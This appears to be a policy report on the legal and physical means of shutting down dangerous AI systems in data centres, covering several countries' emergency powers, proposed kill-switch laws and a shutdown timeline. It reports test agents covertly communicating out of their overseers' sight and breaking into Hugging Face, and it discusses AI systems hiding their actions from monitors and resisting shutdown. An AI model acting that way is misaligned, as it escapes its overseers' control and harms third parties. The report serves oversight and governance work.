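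Using a model over the internet is even less clearly an export. A user sends a prompt and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS treated the remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, provided no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they do not already cover it.

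Commerce could reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unpersuasive, given how the rules treat ordinary software. They don't count giving a foreigner in the United States the runnable version of a program as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes use it to work out the source code that people wrote. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model an export when the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing a runnable program one.

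Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, asking a federal court in Washington to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The government lifted the controls a week later, which left the court with much less to decide.

An order to stop computing could also be challenged on free-speech grounds. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting access to a model would be a prior restraint, a limit on speech before it occurs, which US courts rarely allow. An order to stop an agent from hacking hospitals would be easier to defend, because it would target the agent's actions rather than what a user might learn from it.

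### Acting on a model or a building

The letter worked quickly because Anthropic controlled its customers' access and chose to obey. Although the models were available through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, the Commerce Department had to write to only one company and didn't need to find any data centres. Closing one data centre would have interrupted other tenants' work and left the models running elsewhere.

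But the letter restricted access by foreigners and did not require anybody to stop computing. Anthropic's American staff could apparently have kept running both models internally, or trained a successor, in the same data centres. Export law applies to a domestic data centre only when a foreigner would use what it runs or when technology would leave the country. Export law would also do little about Colgan and colleagues' agent, which the developer can't control.

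Earlier in the year, on 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are all defence contractors, so the ban, read literally, could have cut Anthropic off from much of its computing capacity without any order to a data centre. The US District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record of its reasons "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court's review came months after the ban, which would be too late to help either side in an emergency.

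### Sanctions and defence production

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The President, usually acting through the Treasury or Commerce Department, can then block dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. Both steps can happen in a day. If a foreign company rented a data centre hall in Virginia, such an order could forbid the landlord to keep serving it. An American firm running its own AI agent on American-owned chips would be much harder to reach under IEEPA.

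IEEPA also bars the President from controlling "informational materials". In 2020 the Commerce Department used the Act to try to stop American companies from hosting TikTok's data and carrying its traffic. A federal judge in Pennsylvania blocked the ban on 30 October, before the hosting rules took effect, largely because of this exception. The Harvard Law Review essay says a model and its answers are arguably informational too. It points out that US sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, so the Act can in principle reach hosting.

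The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other work when the President considers this necessary for national defence. The Act's definition of national defence, quoted by the Mercatus Center, includes homeland security and emergency preparedness. In principle, the Commerce Department could place a priority order for a cloud company's entire capacity, which would push every other customer's work off the machines. The department's rules allow it to require a response to an order within as little as six hours in some emergencies. The Act also protects companies that comply against claims by their other customers, more clearly than energy law protects utilities.

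A court might well call such an order a pretext, because the government would be buying computing power to keep others from using it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* discusses a version in which officials openly tell companies to put other work ahead of potentially dangerous models. It says this would be a more aggressive use of the Act than any before, and that no administration has used the power to allocate resources since the end of the Cold War. The Act was due to expire in September 2025, so any use now depends on Congress having renewed it.

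Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, considered whether the President could make developers submit their models for review before release. They found the Defense Production Act an unlikely basis and thought the case for IEEPA or the Communications Act was weaker still. Courts might be more sympathetic to an order in an actual emergency than to routine reviews, but the government would still need a statute whose wording covered the order.

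### Closing network connections

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 contains the most drastic power. Congress added it in January 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The President can close "any facility or station for wire communication" and have its equipment removed after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. The notes to the US Code's *Title 47—Telecommunications § 606* record that the President has delegated this power to the director of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, who can act once the President has made the proclamation. In principle, the whole process could take less than a day.

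JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025) describes the section's powers as available in wartime or a national emergency, but the section sets a stricter condition for wire facilities. A national emergency is enough for the President to close radio stations and some devices that emit radio waves, while closing a wire facility requires war or the threat of war. An attack on hospitals by an AI system with no foreign state behind it would be hard to classify as either.

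It is also unclear how much of a data centre counts as a wire facility. The fibre connections and routers probably do, because the Act covers equipment incidental to sending messages. The servers are harder to include because they mostly calculate. Cutting only the connections would separate an agent from its targets but might leave a training run going. Colgan and colleagues warn that officials would have to reach many private network companies, and that missing even one path could defeat the order.

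A company that disobeys can be fined at most $5,000, which is trivial for the owner of a large data centre, although employees could go to prison for a year. The section provides compensation when the government uses or controls a facility, but does not clearly provide any when the government closes one, so the owner of a closed facility would have good reason to sue.

| US power | Trigger | Who decides | Earliest effect | Reach over a domestic data centre |
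|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | A legal claim and a threat of immediate harm | A judge | Hours to days | Specific machines or the whole site |
| Export-control letter | A risk of foreign military-intelligence use, or an emerging technology essential to security | Commerce Department | Immediate | Foreigners' access and technology leaving the country |
| IEEPA | A declared emergency over a mainly foreign threat | President | The same day | Dealings that involve a foreign interest |
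| Defense Production Act | A need for national defence | President, through agencies such as Commerce | Hours, under the emergency rules | Could displace other users' work |
| Communications Act, section 706 | A proclaimed war or threat of war | President | The same day | Network connections, and perhaps the site |

### Britain

Ministers could use the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 to close a running data centre, although the Act doesn't mention AI. The King, on their advice, can make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. A senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would cause serious delay. The Act lists disruption to health services, money supplies and communications as threats to human welfare, so an AI system disabling hospitals could qualify even if the country had plenty of electricity. The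 regulations can ban specified activities and allow officials to confiscate or destroy property.

Ministers would have to be satisfied that the need was urgent, that existing law might not be enough, and that the measures were proportionate. The regulations last no more than 30 days, and they lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them. A minister could sign them on the first day, but only after officials had drafted them. The government has little experience from which to judge how long drafting would take, because it did not use the power even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

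As introduced, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give ministers a more routine power to direct a regulated company to act when a threat to its systems endangered national security. A company that did not comply could be fined up to £17 million or 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A minister could probably use this power to make an operator isolate or switch off machines in a running facility. But if nobody had compromised the data centre's own systems, and the AI system was doing what its owner wanted, the operator could argue that the power did not apply.

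In Britain, the Communications Act 2003 already allows a minister to order Ofcom to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a communications network or service, for reasons of public safety or national security. Such an order would cut connections to a data centre without stopping its machines.

According to a Mondaq article, British export controls might also cover some AI software but would not directly stop a British company from using British technology at home. Hosting a foreign company's model in Britain offers no protection from an order like Anthropic's, the article notes, because the company can withdraw the service remotely. A foreign government may therefore be able to stop a model in a British data centre faster than British ministers could.

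### Australia

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 contains a power that clearly covers computers in operation. The Minister for Home Affairs can authorise the department's secretary to direct a company to do, or stop doing, a specified thing. This requires an incident that affects a critical infrastructure asset and puts the country's stability, defence or national security at serious risk. The company must be unwilling or unable to deal with the incident itself, and there must be no other regulatory system that could deal with it effectively.

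The minister can give the authorisation orally, so the government could act within hours. The authorisation lasts up to 20 days. Disobeying a direction is a crime, and a company that complies in good faith is protected from lawsuits. If a direction would not work, the government can ask the Australian Signals Directorate, its cyber intelligence agency, to intervene. If the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister both agree, the agency can alter programs or disconnect computers itself.

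The minister can authorise directions to a data centre that is not on Australia's critical infrastructure register, as long as the incident affects a critical asset, such as a hospital or power company. This is because the power extends to other companies in the Act's listed sectors, which include data storage and processing. It should therefore cover an agent that attacked hospitals from a leased hall near Sydney. It would not cover a training run that had not affected any critical asset and was not about to. It also might not cover a data centre that a developer ran purely for itself, because that might not count as part of the data-storage sector.

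### The European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission could begin enforcing these rules in August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission acts, although it can shorten or skip this period in urgent cases.

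This power does not apply to the data centre itself, so a provider could withdraw a model from European customers and keep running it in the same building for customers elsewhere. The Act also exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could not use this power to stop a training run. Mondaq questions how well the Act would work against an AI system that caused harm in Europe from servers outside it.

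National authorities have more direct powers over the buildings. The NIS2 directive requires member states to let their cyber security authorities give larger data-centre companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. An authority could probably use this power to make a company isolate infected machines. It is less clear that the authority could close a data hall if the hall's own systems were secure but a tenant's AI agent was attacking somebody else. Governments also keep police and national-security powers, which differ from country to country.

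### China

Chinese authorities have powers over AI models, networks and buildings. Under the 2023 rules on public generative AI services, regulators can order a provider to suspend a service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious. Like the EU's AI Act, these rules don't cover models that a company develops but doesn't offer to the public. The Cybersecurity Law lets authorities temporarily restrict network communications in a particular area to protect national security or deal with a major public-security incident, if the State Council, China's cabinet, approves.

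The Emergency Response Law goes further by letting the authorities control buildings, equipment, electricity and fuel within a specified area during a public-security emergency. This would cover a running data centre and its generators. The law does not define a misbehaving AI system as such an emergency, but an operator would have little chance of getting a court to block an order.

Chinese officials have closed computing sites on a large scale before. In June 2021 the government of Sichuan province told power companies to cut off 26 suspected cryptocurrency mining projects within about two days. Other provinces were closing cryptocurrency mines at about the same time. Because the authorities wanted all of the mining to stop, they did not have to find out what each machine was calculating. Some miners secretly resumed within months, which suggests that even broad powers over buildings work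 only while officials can find the machines.

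## What new shutdown powers have been proposed?

Legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed giving officials explicit power to shut down a dangerous AI system, but neither proposal appears to have become law by December 2026. The American bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security give orders to large AI companies, and the main British proposal would let a minister close a data centre. Neither would clearly cover a small firm that runs its own AI agent on rented machines.

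### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said on 21 July that it had been testing the cyber capabilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that they found a way to exchange 70,000 messages and files through a message board over several days without anyone noticing. About 700 of them carried out the attack. Anthropic then checked its own agents and found comparable incidents.

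The attack did not prompt the two main proposals, though it gave supporters of new powers their best example. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, had tabled his amendment by early June. The sponsor's office has published a draft of the American bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), that is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's statement. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko has cited the attack in support of a different change, giving statutory powers to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models.

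### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. It may differ in detail from the draft of ten days earlier.

The draft Act would cover an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, $100 million buys 40 million chip-hours, or about 17 days on 100,000 chips. A company would be covered if it operated such a system, offered it to others, and earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. A developer that released its first product in January could therefore avoid coverage until the following year. The Secretary would have to revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after, and officials could use those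 revisions to close this gap.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off all its users or only a suspect account, and shut it down completely. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. One kind is unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. The other kinds require no damage. They include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, an AI system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

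Incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing" do not count, which could have excluded the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could have argued that its agents were in a structured test. The government could have replied that the draft defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents left that environment when they broke into another company's systems. It is also unclear whether an order could cover an unreleased model, because the definition of a covered company depends on the technology it makes available to others. For the same reason, the Act would probably not let the Secretary stop a training run.

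The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to comply as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had obeyed. Officials would then verify compliance, inspecting the site if necessary.

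The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The draft sets no expiry date for an order, whereas a grid security order lapses after 15 days unless the Secretary renews it.

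A company that broke the Act's ordinary rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, and one that defied an emergency order up to $20 million a day. The smallest covered company would earn about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine would be a strong threat. But the Secretary could impose it only after giving the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing. If a company refused to comply on the first night, it would be faster for the Attorney General to ask a federal court for an order.

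### Who would have to obey

The Secretary could give emergency orders only to the covered company. A colocation owner would not be covered, because it does not operate the AI system or offer it to anyone. The electricity utility would not be covered either. A cloud company might itself be covered if it sold access to a large model and earned enough from it.

If the developer's own shutdown controls failed, the Secretary would have no power under the Act to make the landlord open a breaker. The landlord could agree to help, but the draft does not protect the landlord from lawsuits by other tenants.

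PolicyRisk (2026) listed 11 cosponsors for the bill by 5 October, nine Democrats and two Republicans, and no roll-call votes. The bill is probably still pending as of December. It will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

California's legislature passed a similar bill, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut off a customer's machines, which H.R. 9917 does not. California's later AI safety law, Senate Bill 53, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, deal mainly with safety plans and incident reports and do not give officials emergency power to order a shutdown.

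### The British amendments

Sobel tried to amend Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to add a shutdown power. He worked on the amendment with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. Eleven other MPs supported it: seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent. On 2 June he said in a debate on national emergencies that AI and data centres were one of two kinds of emergency needing agility and long-term planning, according to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026).

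The UK Parliament amendment *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would have allowed regulations giving a minister power to direct the shutdown of a data centre or of an AI system that the centre used or deployed. Even if the amendment had passed, nobody could have used the power until ministers made those regulations.

The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in the network and information systems the Bill covers. The failure would also have to pose a "catastrophic risk", meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life. This test is much stricter than the American one, which an AI system could meet by hiding something from its monitors. The AI system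 would have to be available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, which would exclude most models still in training.

The regulations would have to require AI data centres to have the equipment to carry out a shutdown and a secure line for the minister to use, and to hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House.

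Failing to meet these requirements would be an offence. If officials reasonably believed that an operator had committed this offence or might be about to, the regulations could let them close the premises or turn off the systems themselves. The operator could then ask the High Court to cancel or change their action, or to award compensation. As drafted, the offence covers the equipment, the secure line, the exercises and the steps before reopening, but it doesn't list refusing a minister's order, so the regulations would have needed a separate penalty for that.

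The Bill went to the Lords in June without the amendment. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed a similar power, which he called a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort. His proposal would also have let the government shut down data centres during a national security threat, according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports that Sobel was planning a separate AI Security Bill, which would "effectively halt the development of superintelligent AI".

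The government resisted the kill switch but made its own proposals in October. HSF Kramer report that the National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute are working out how to respond to incidents involving autonomous agents. Smith (2026) reports in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that a new government clause would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise companies that refused. A developer could fall under the clause as a "critical supplier" if a British power company or data centre used its model. Ministers would gain information and influence over developers, but the powers to inspect and test models are not powers to switch them off.

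### One site under both proposals

A hypothetical colocation campus has three halls of 20 MW each. The developer renting Hall A has $3 billion in annual revenue from AI. It sells access to its model, which also runs at sites in other countries. A logistics firm in Hall B runs an agent for its own use, built on a model it downloaded for free. Hall C holds patient records for several hospitals.

Suppose the campus is in Virginia and the model in Hall A starts breaking into power companies' systems against its developer's wishes. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary could order the developer to restrict or stop the model. The order would bind the company wherever its machines were, so it could cover the copies abroad too. But the Secretary could not order the campus owner to cut off Hall A.

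If the campus were near London, a minister with Sobel's powers could direct the shutdown of the model or of the whole campus. The owner would already have the necessary equipment and have practised using it. Whether the owner could cut off Hall A and leave the hospitals' records running would depend on what equipment the regulations required. Copies of the model abroad would keep running.

The agent in Hall B would be harder to stop under either proposal. The firm does not sell access to the agent, so the Secretary could not give the firm an order. The company that released the original model might be covered, but it could not stop a copy on someone else's machines. In Britain, the agent would not meet the availability test unless the firm also supplied it to many people or to essential services. Colgan and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that a mid-sized firm runs on rented machines,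 and it could fall outside both proposals for the same reasons.

If the logistics firm were instead using the developer's model over the internet, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend the firm's account. That would probably be the least disruptive order under either proposal, because it would not affect the other tenants or the developer's other customers.

| Possible order | AI Kill Switch Act | Sobel's amendment |
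|---|---|---|
| Developer in Hall A must stop its model | Yes | Yes, in a catastrophic emergency |
| Campus owner must cut power to Hall A | No | Probably, in a catastrophic emergency |
| Developer must stop copies abroad | Probably | No |
| Firm in Hall B must stop its private agent | No | Probably not |
| Utility must disconnect the campus | No | Not clearly |

### Arguments for and against

A government could realistically use a shutdown power against a company it disliked. In 2026 the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on grounds that a federal court later called "slim". The American bill offers weak protection against such misuse because its trigger is so broad. AI systems often pursue a goal slightly different from the one their developers intended, and a hostile Secretary could look for a minor example and call it a loss of control. The bill's proportionality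 requirement would help, but a company might be offline for weeks before a court ruled.

Supporters can reply that officials already act without a clear law. Anthropic withdrew two models worldwide in June because of an export-control letter whose legal basis was doubtful, and Lieu and Moran pointed to the events of 12 June when they introduced their bill. Lieu wants the government to have "clear authority and process" (Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026). Under the bill, the Secretary would have to explain the decision to Congress, and the company would know which court could review it. This is a good argument for a statute, but a narrower trigger would make it safer.

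Criminals or foreign spies might also misuse the equipment. In the Commons debate on the Bill, an MP said that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China, and that these could have disabled whole transport networks, according to UK Parliament. A remote switch in every large data centre would be an even more attractive target. The risk would be much lower if the secure line carried only a verified instruction to staff on the site, who would then operate the switch. This would delay a shutdown by a few minutes and require trained staff at all hours.

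Another objection is that a kill switch would make people feel safer than they are. Newsom gave a similar reason for his 2024 veto, warning that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. The Hugging Face attack supports this objection, because the agents exchanged messages for days before anyone noticed, and an official can't order a shutdown of something nobody has noticed. The American bill would give companies up to 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, which is too slow for an emergency. Regular exercises would at least reveal a switch that didn't work. Sobel's amendment would require them, but the American draft would not.

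A shutdown could also harm people unconnected to the dangerous system. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) describes concerns about businesses that rely on a model the government might suddenly turn off. The American bill addresses this risk better than the British amendment because it would require the Secretary to consider milder measures and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when setting the rules for covered companies. A British minister could close a whole data centre, and although the High Court might later award compensation, that would do little to help a hospital that lost its patient records during an operation. Officials would need a list of each site's tenants before an emergency, and Britain's planned register would not initially include one.

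Britain also relies heavily on models that run abroad. ITPro says a kill switch would solve only half of the national security problem while British firms depend on foreign technology. If a British minister closed every AI data centre in the country, a model in Virginia could still attack British hospitals. The government's October clause would give it more influence over the foreign developer, but Smith warns that extra regulation could delay access to the models that British companies need for defence. Smith cites Centre for the Governance of AI research that found 7 per cent of model releases reached the UK later than the US or not at all, compared with 11 per cent for the EU. Those figures measure existing delays and don't show how much an emergency power would worsen them.

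Without a clear shutdown power, officials might spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about the law, and a company willing to cooperate might wait for its lawyers. The legal gap is wider in the United States, where officials would normally need a judge's approval to stop a domestic system. British ministers could already make emergency regulations to close a data centre, so the most useful part of Sobel's proposal is probably the preparation. Parliament could require the equipment, the secure line and the exercises without giving ministers a new power to order a shutdown.

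## Would cutting the power stop an AI system in time?

Cutting the power would stop an AI system that ran only in one known building, once the building's backup supply was also off. In the United States, this would probably take days, and most of the delay would come before anyone switched off the power. Colgan and colleagues conclude that US officials have no fast and lawful way to do this, and call cutting power from the grid "at best a weak backstop".

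Their paper is about a mid-level danger, in which a moderately capable system runs on identifiable machines and its developer can't turn it off. They think officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles if civilisation were threatened. If an AI agent had broken into a few hundred organisations, the harm would be serious, but a utility's lawyers would still expect a valid order. The paper covers only US authorities and only sites where finished models run, so it does not deal with stopping a training run.

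### Six levels of response

Colgan and colleagues arrange the possible responses as a ladder, from the most precise to the most disruptive.

| Level | Action | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monitor the system | Developer, or the firm using the model | Nobody notices the problem |
| 2 | Disconnect it from networks and revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud company | Nobody has a full list of its accounts |
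| 3 | Shut down the model | Developer | The model is running on machines the developer doesn't control |
| 4 | Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or can't be reached, and a court order takes time |
| 5 | Force network companies to disconnect the site | Internet carriers and exchanges, colocation owner | Officials have to reach many companies, using untested powers |
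| 6 | Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | The site has backup power, or the system uses machines abroad |

Levels 4 and 6 can both involve cutting power, but at different points. The operator can open a breaker between the generators and the racks, while the utility can disconnect only the line coming into the site.

AI companies are trying to make the first three levels faster. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Such a system could act long before a judge had begun to consider an application, but only on machines the company controlled.

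Nobody cut the power in the two best-known cases of an AI system being stopped in 2026. Hugging Face's own defences ended the July attack, and Anthropic withdrew its two models in June by closing users' access. In both cases, a company that directly controlled the affected systems was willing to act.

### How an order to cut the power could fail

Colgan and colleagues identify five reasons an order could fail, including the difficulty of finding the machines, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

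Finding the machines may be the hardest physical step. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) describes shutdown as technically fairly straightforward for a system confined to data centres, but warns that tracing a rogue system to its hardware could be very difficult or even impossible. No American register records which models run in a leased data hall, so investigators would have to trace the system back from its victims.

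Backup power could keep a site running for hours or days after the utility disconnected it, and the utility might not know whether the site was still running. After thousands of megawatts of demand left the Virginia grid in July 2026, nobody disclosed how many sites had switched to backup, or which ones. Utilities and PJM still need real-time tools to show how much backup generation is running and when demand will return to the grid, according to a Russian trade report, ServerNews' *Сбой в «Аллее дата-центров» привёл к мгновенному отключению 3 ГВт мощностей*. In October the federal government again authorised a power company to direct large customers onto backup supplies in an emergency, according to Combs (2026), *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*. Such an order would keep sites running rather than shut them down.

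Legal authority is unclear because American energy statutes mostly apply to problems on the grid, and most other powers depend on a judge or a foreign connection. The gap extends beyond American electricity law. *The Law of Stop* surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop a system in only seven. None of the seven fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve, or when the system may run again.

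Even with clear authority, officials could lose time deciding whether to use it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) for the research organisation RAND, found no clear threshold at which loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety frameworks also differed on when to escalate. A developer might hesitate for commercial reasons, the firm using the system might see nothing wrong in its logs, and officials might wait for both.

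*The Law of Stop* gives an example of people hesitating to stop a much simpler machine. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button, which anyone was allowed to use. He died ten days later. An official deciding whether to close part of a data centre would face a less obvious hazard and have more reason to fear being wrong.

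A capable AI system might also evade or resist a shutdown. Colgan and colleagues accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the system can do this faster than officials can act.

### A timeline for ten racks

To estimate the delays, suppose the hypothetical three-hall campus is in Virginia and the logistics firm leases ten racks in Hall B, with 720 chips and an IT load of about 1.5 MW. Without the firm knowing, its AI agent begins breaking into hospitals and power companies. The landlord has enough diesel to run all three halls for 48 hours.

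The ranges below are rough. The last column lists any real event or rule that supports one end of a range. All other figures are assumptions.

| Step | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Somebody notices | 3 to 21 days | Low end: OpenAI's agents exchanged messages unnoticed for several days. High end: the hypothetical case in Colgan and colleagues, which lasts several weeks |
| 2. Investigators trace the attacks to the firm | 12 to 96 hours | High end: OpenAI's tracing of the Hugging Face attack. Low end assumed |
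| 3. They find the building, the racks and the people in charge | 6 to 72 hours | Assumed |
| 4. Officials agree that it is an emergency and choose a legal route | 24 to 72 hours | Low end: the 24-hour scramble before the June letter to Anthropic. High end assumed |
| 5. Lawyers gather evidence and a judge signs an order | 6 to 72 hours | Assumed |
| 6. Officials serve the order on the landlord | 1 to 12 hours | Assumed |
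| 7. The landlord's staff disconnect the racks | 30 to 60 minutes | Low end: the time Texas allowed a planned data centre to shed its load. High end assumed |
| If only the utility acts: backup runs out | 12 to 48 hours more | Low end: the Uptime Institute's minimum fuel store. High end assumed |

The four-day figure for tracing comes from *The Law of Stop*. Hugging Face stopped the attack without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. OpenAI was searching its own systems, so an outside investigator without access to the firm's records could easily take longer.

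The seven steps take 5 to 35 days in total. Noticing the problem takes about 60 per cent of that time at either end of the range. The remaining steps take 2 to 14 days if done one after another. A well-organised team would finish sooner, because lawyers could start drafting while investigators were still tracing the attacks.

It is less clear which of the later steps matters most. Heatmap News describes the obstacle to a fast shutdown as mainly legal, and the timeline partly supports that. Agreeing that there is an emergency and getting the order take 30 to 144 hours. Tracing the attacks and finding the racks take 18 to 168 hours, so in a slow case they take longer than the legal steps.

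Evidence from past incidents also suggests that the law is only part of the problem. *The Law of Stop* analyses 1,213 of about 1,400 entries in a public database of AI incidents. Nobody stopped the system in about 80 per cent of the incidents analysed. In cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, somebody could usually have intervened but had no clear authority to do so. There was usually no technical means of stopping agents and physical machines. The finding is only a rough guide to what would happen in Hall B, because two language models classified the incidents, following rules fixed in advance, and most of the incidents were far less serious than an attack on hospitals.

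The last row of the table shows why the utility is a poor choice here. Disconnecting a campus with 60 MW of IT load to stop 1.5 MW would also put the hospitals' records in Hall C on backup power. Officials would ask the utility only if the landlord had refused to help, and then nobody on the site would turn off the generators. If the tenants of Halls A and C moved their work elsewhere and shut down, the generators' fuel could run Hall B for six days.

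A telephone call could be much quicker than any of this. If the firm believed the investigators, it could stop its own agent without an order. If false logs had misled the firm, the investigators might do better to call the landlord, but the landlord would risk a lawsuit by cutting off the racks voluntarily.

### What officials could prepare

If officials already had a confidential file listing each hall's tenants, the breakers that serve them and a phone number answered at night, finding the racks and serving the order might each take 30 minutes to 2 hours. That would save 6 to 80 hours. The file would also make a narrow order easier to write, since the judge could name the ten racks and leave everyone else's power on.

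The file would not reduce the time lost to disagreement and paperwork. If officials had agreed beforehand what counted as an emergency, they might decide in 2 to 6 hours. With draft court papers ready and a judge on call, they might get the court order in another 2 to 12 hours. These figures are assumptions too, but together the preparations would reduce the time after detection to between about 18 hours and 5 days. Most of that time would be spent tracing the attacks.

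A list of buildings could shorten that work a little if it included internet addresses. The EU's security registry already collects the address ranges each data-centre company uses, but none of the American energy schemes does. An investigator who found an address in a hospital's records could look up which company to call. The company would still have to identify the customer using that address.

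Noticing the problem sooner would save the most time, and power records can't help much with that. Somani and colleagues point out that detection depends largely on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. They recommend shared criteria for recognising loss of control, mandatory reporting, and protected channels for developers' employees to raise an alarm. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days for a report, which is longer than all the later steps in the slow version of the timeline.

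Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. The criticism applies to the American bill, which would give the landlord no duties. It applies less to the British amendment, which includes a secure line and regular exercises, but their paper covers only the United States.

### Electricity as a last resort

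The main argument for keeping the option of a power cut is that it can work when software controls have failed. Somebody has to know that an account exists to revoke it, and needs working access to a model to shut it down. A technician can open a breaker without either, and without understanding the model.

How much a power cut adds to software controls depends on whether the two tend to fail together. Suppose, for illustration, that software controls fail in 10 of every 100 emergencies and that a power cut works half the time. If the failures are independent, both methods fail in 5 of the 100. If whatever defeats the software also defeats the power cut nine times out of ten, both fail in 9, only one fewer than with no power cut.

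Some failures would probably affect both methods. Neither works if nobody notices the problem, or while people are arguing about whether there is an emergency. Colgan and colleagues warn that the failures higher up the ladder are not independent of each other. But a technician could still open a breaker by hand if a password were lost or a management system broke. A power cut is therefore more useful against faulty or missing software controls than against slow institutions.

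Frontier AI also depends on buildings that are hard to hide or move. Officials who wanted to stop a training run at the hypothetical 100 MW campus would already know where it was and who ran it. The campus has generators for only 20 MW, so disconnecting its power line would remove four-fifths of its power within minutes, once the batteries ran down, and would probably halt the run.

The argument is weaker for finished models, which can run in smaller, less conspicuous places. Even the large sites are becoming harder to track. The Harvard count of 403 hyperscale data centres used data that ended in April 2025. Gianluca Guidi, who led the count, says the United States now has more than twice as many, according to CBS News' *Largest data centers in the U.S. use as much electricity as some*.

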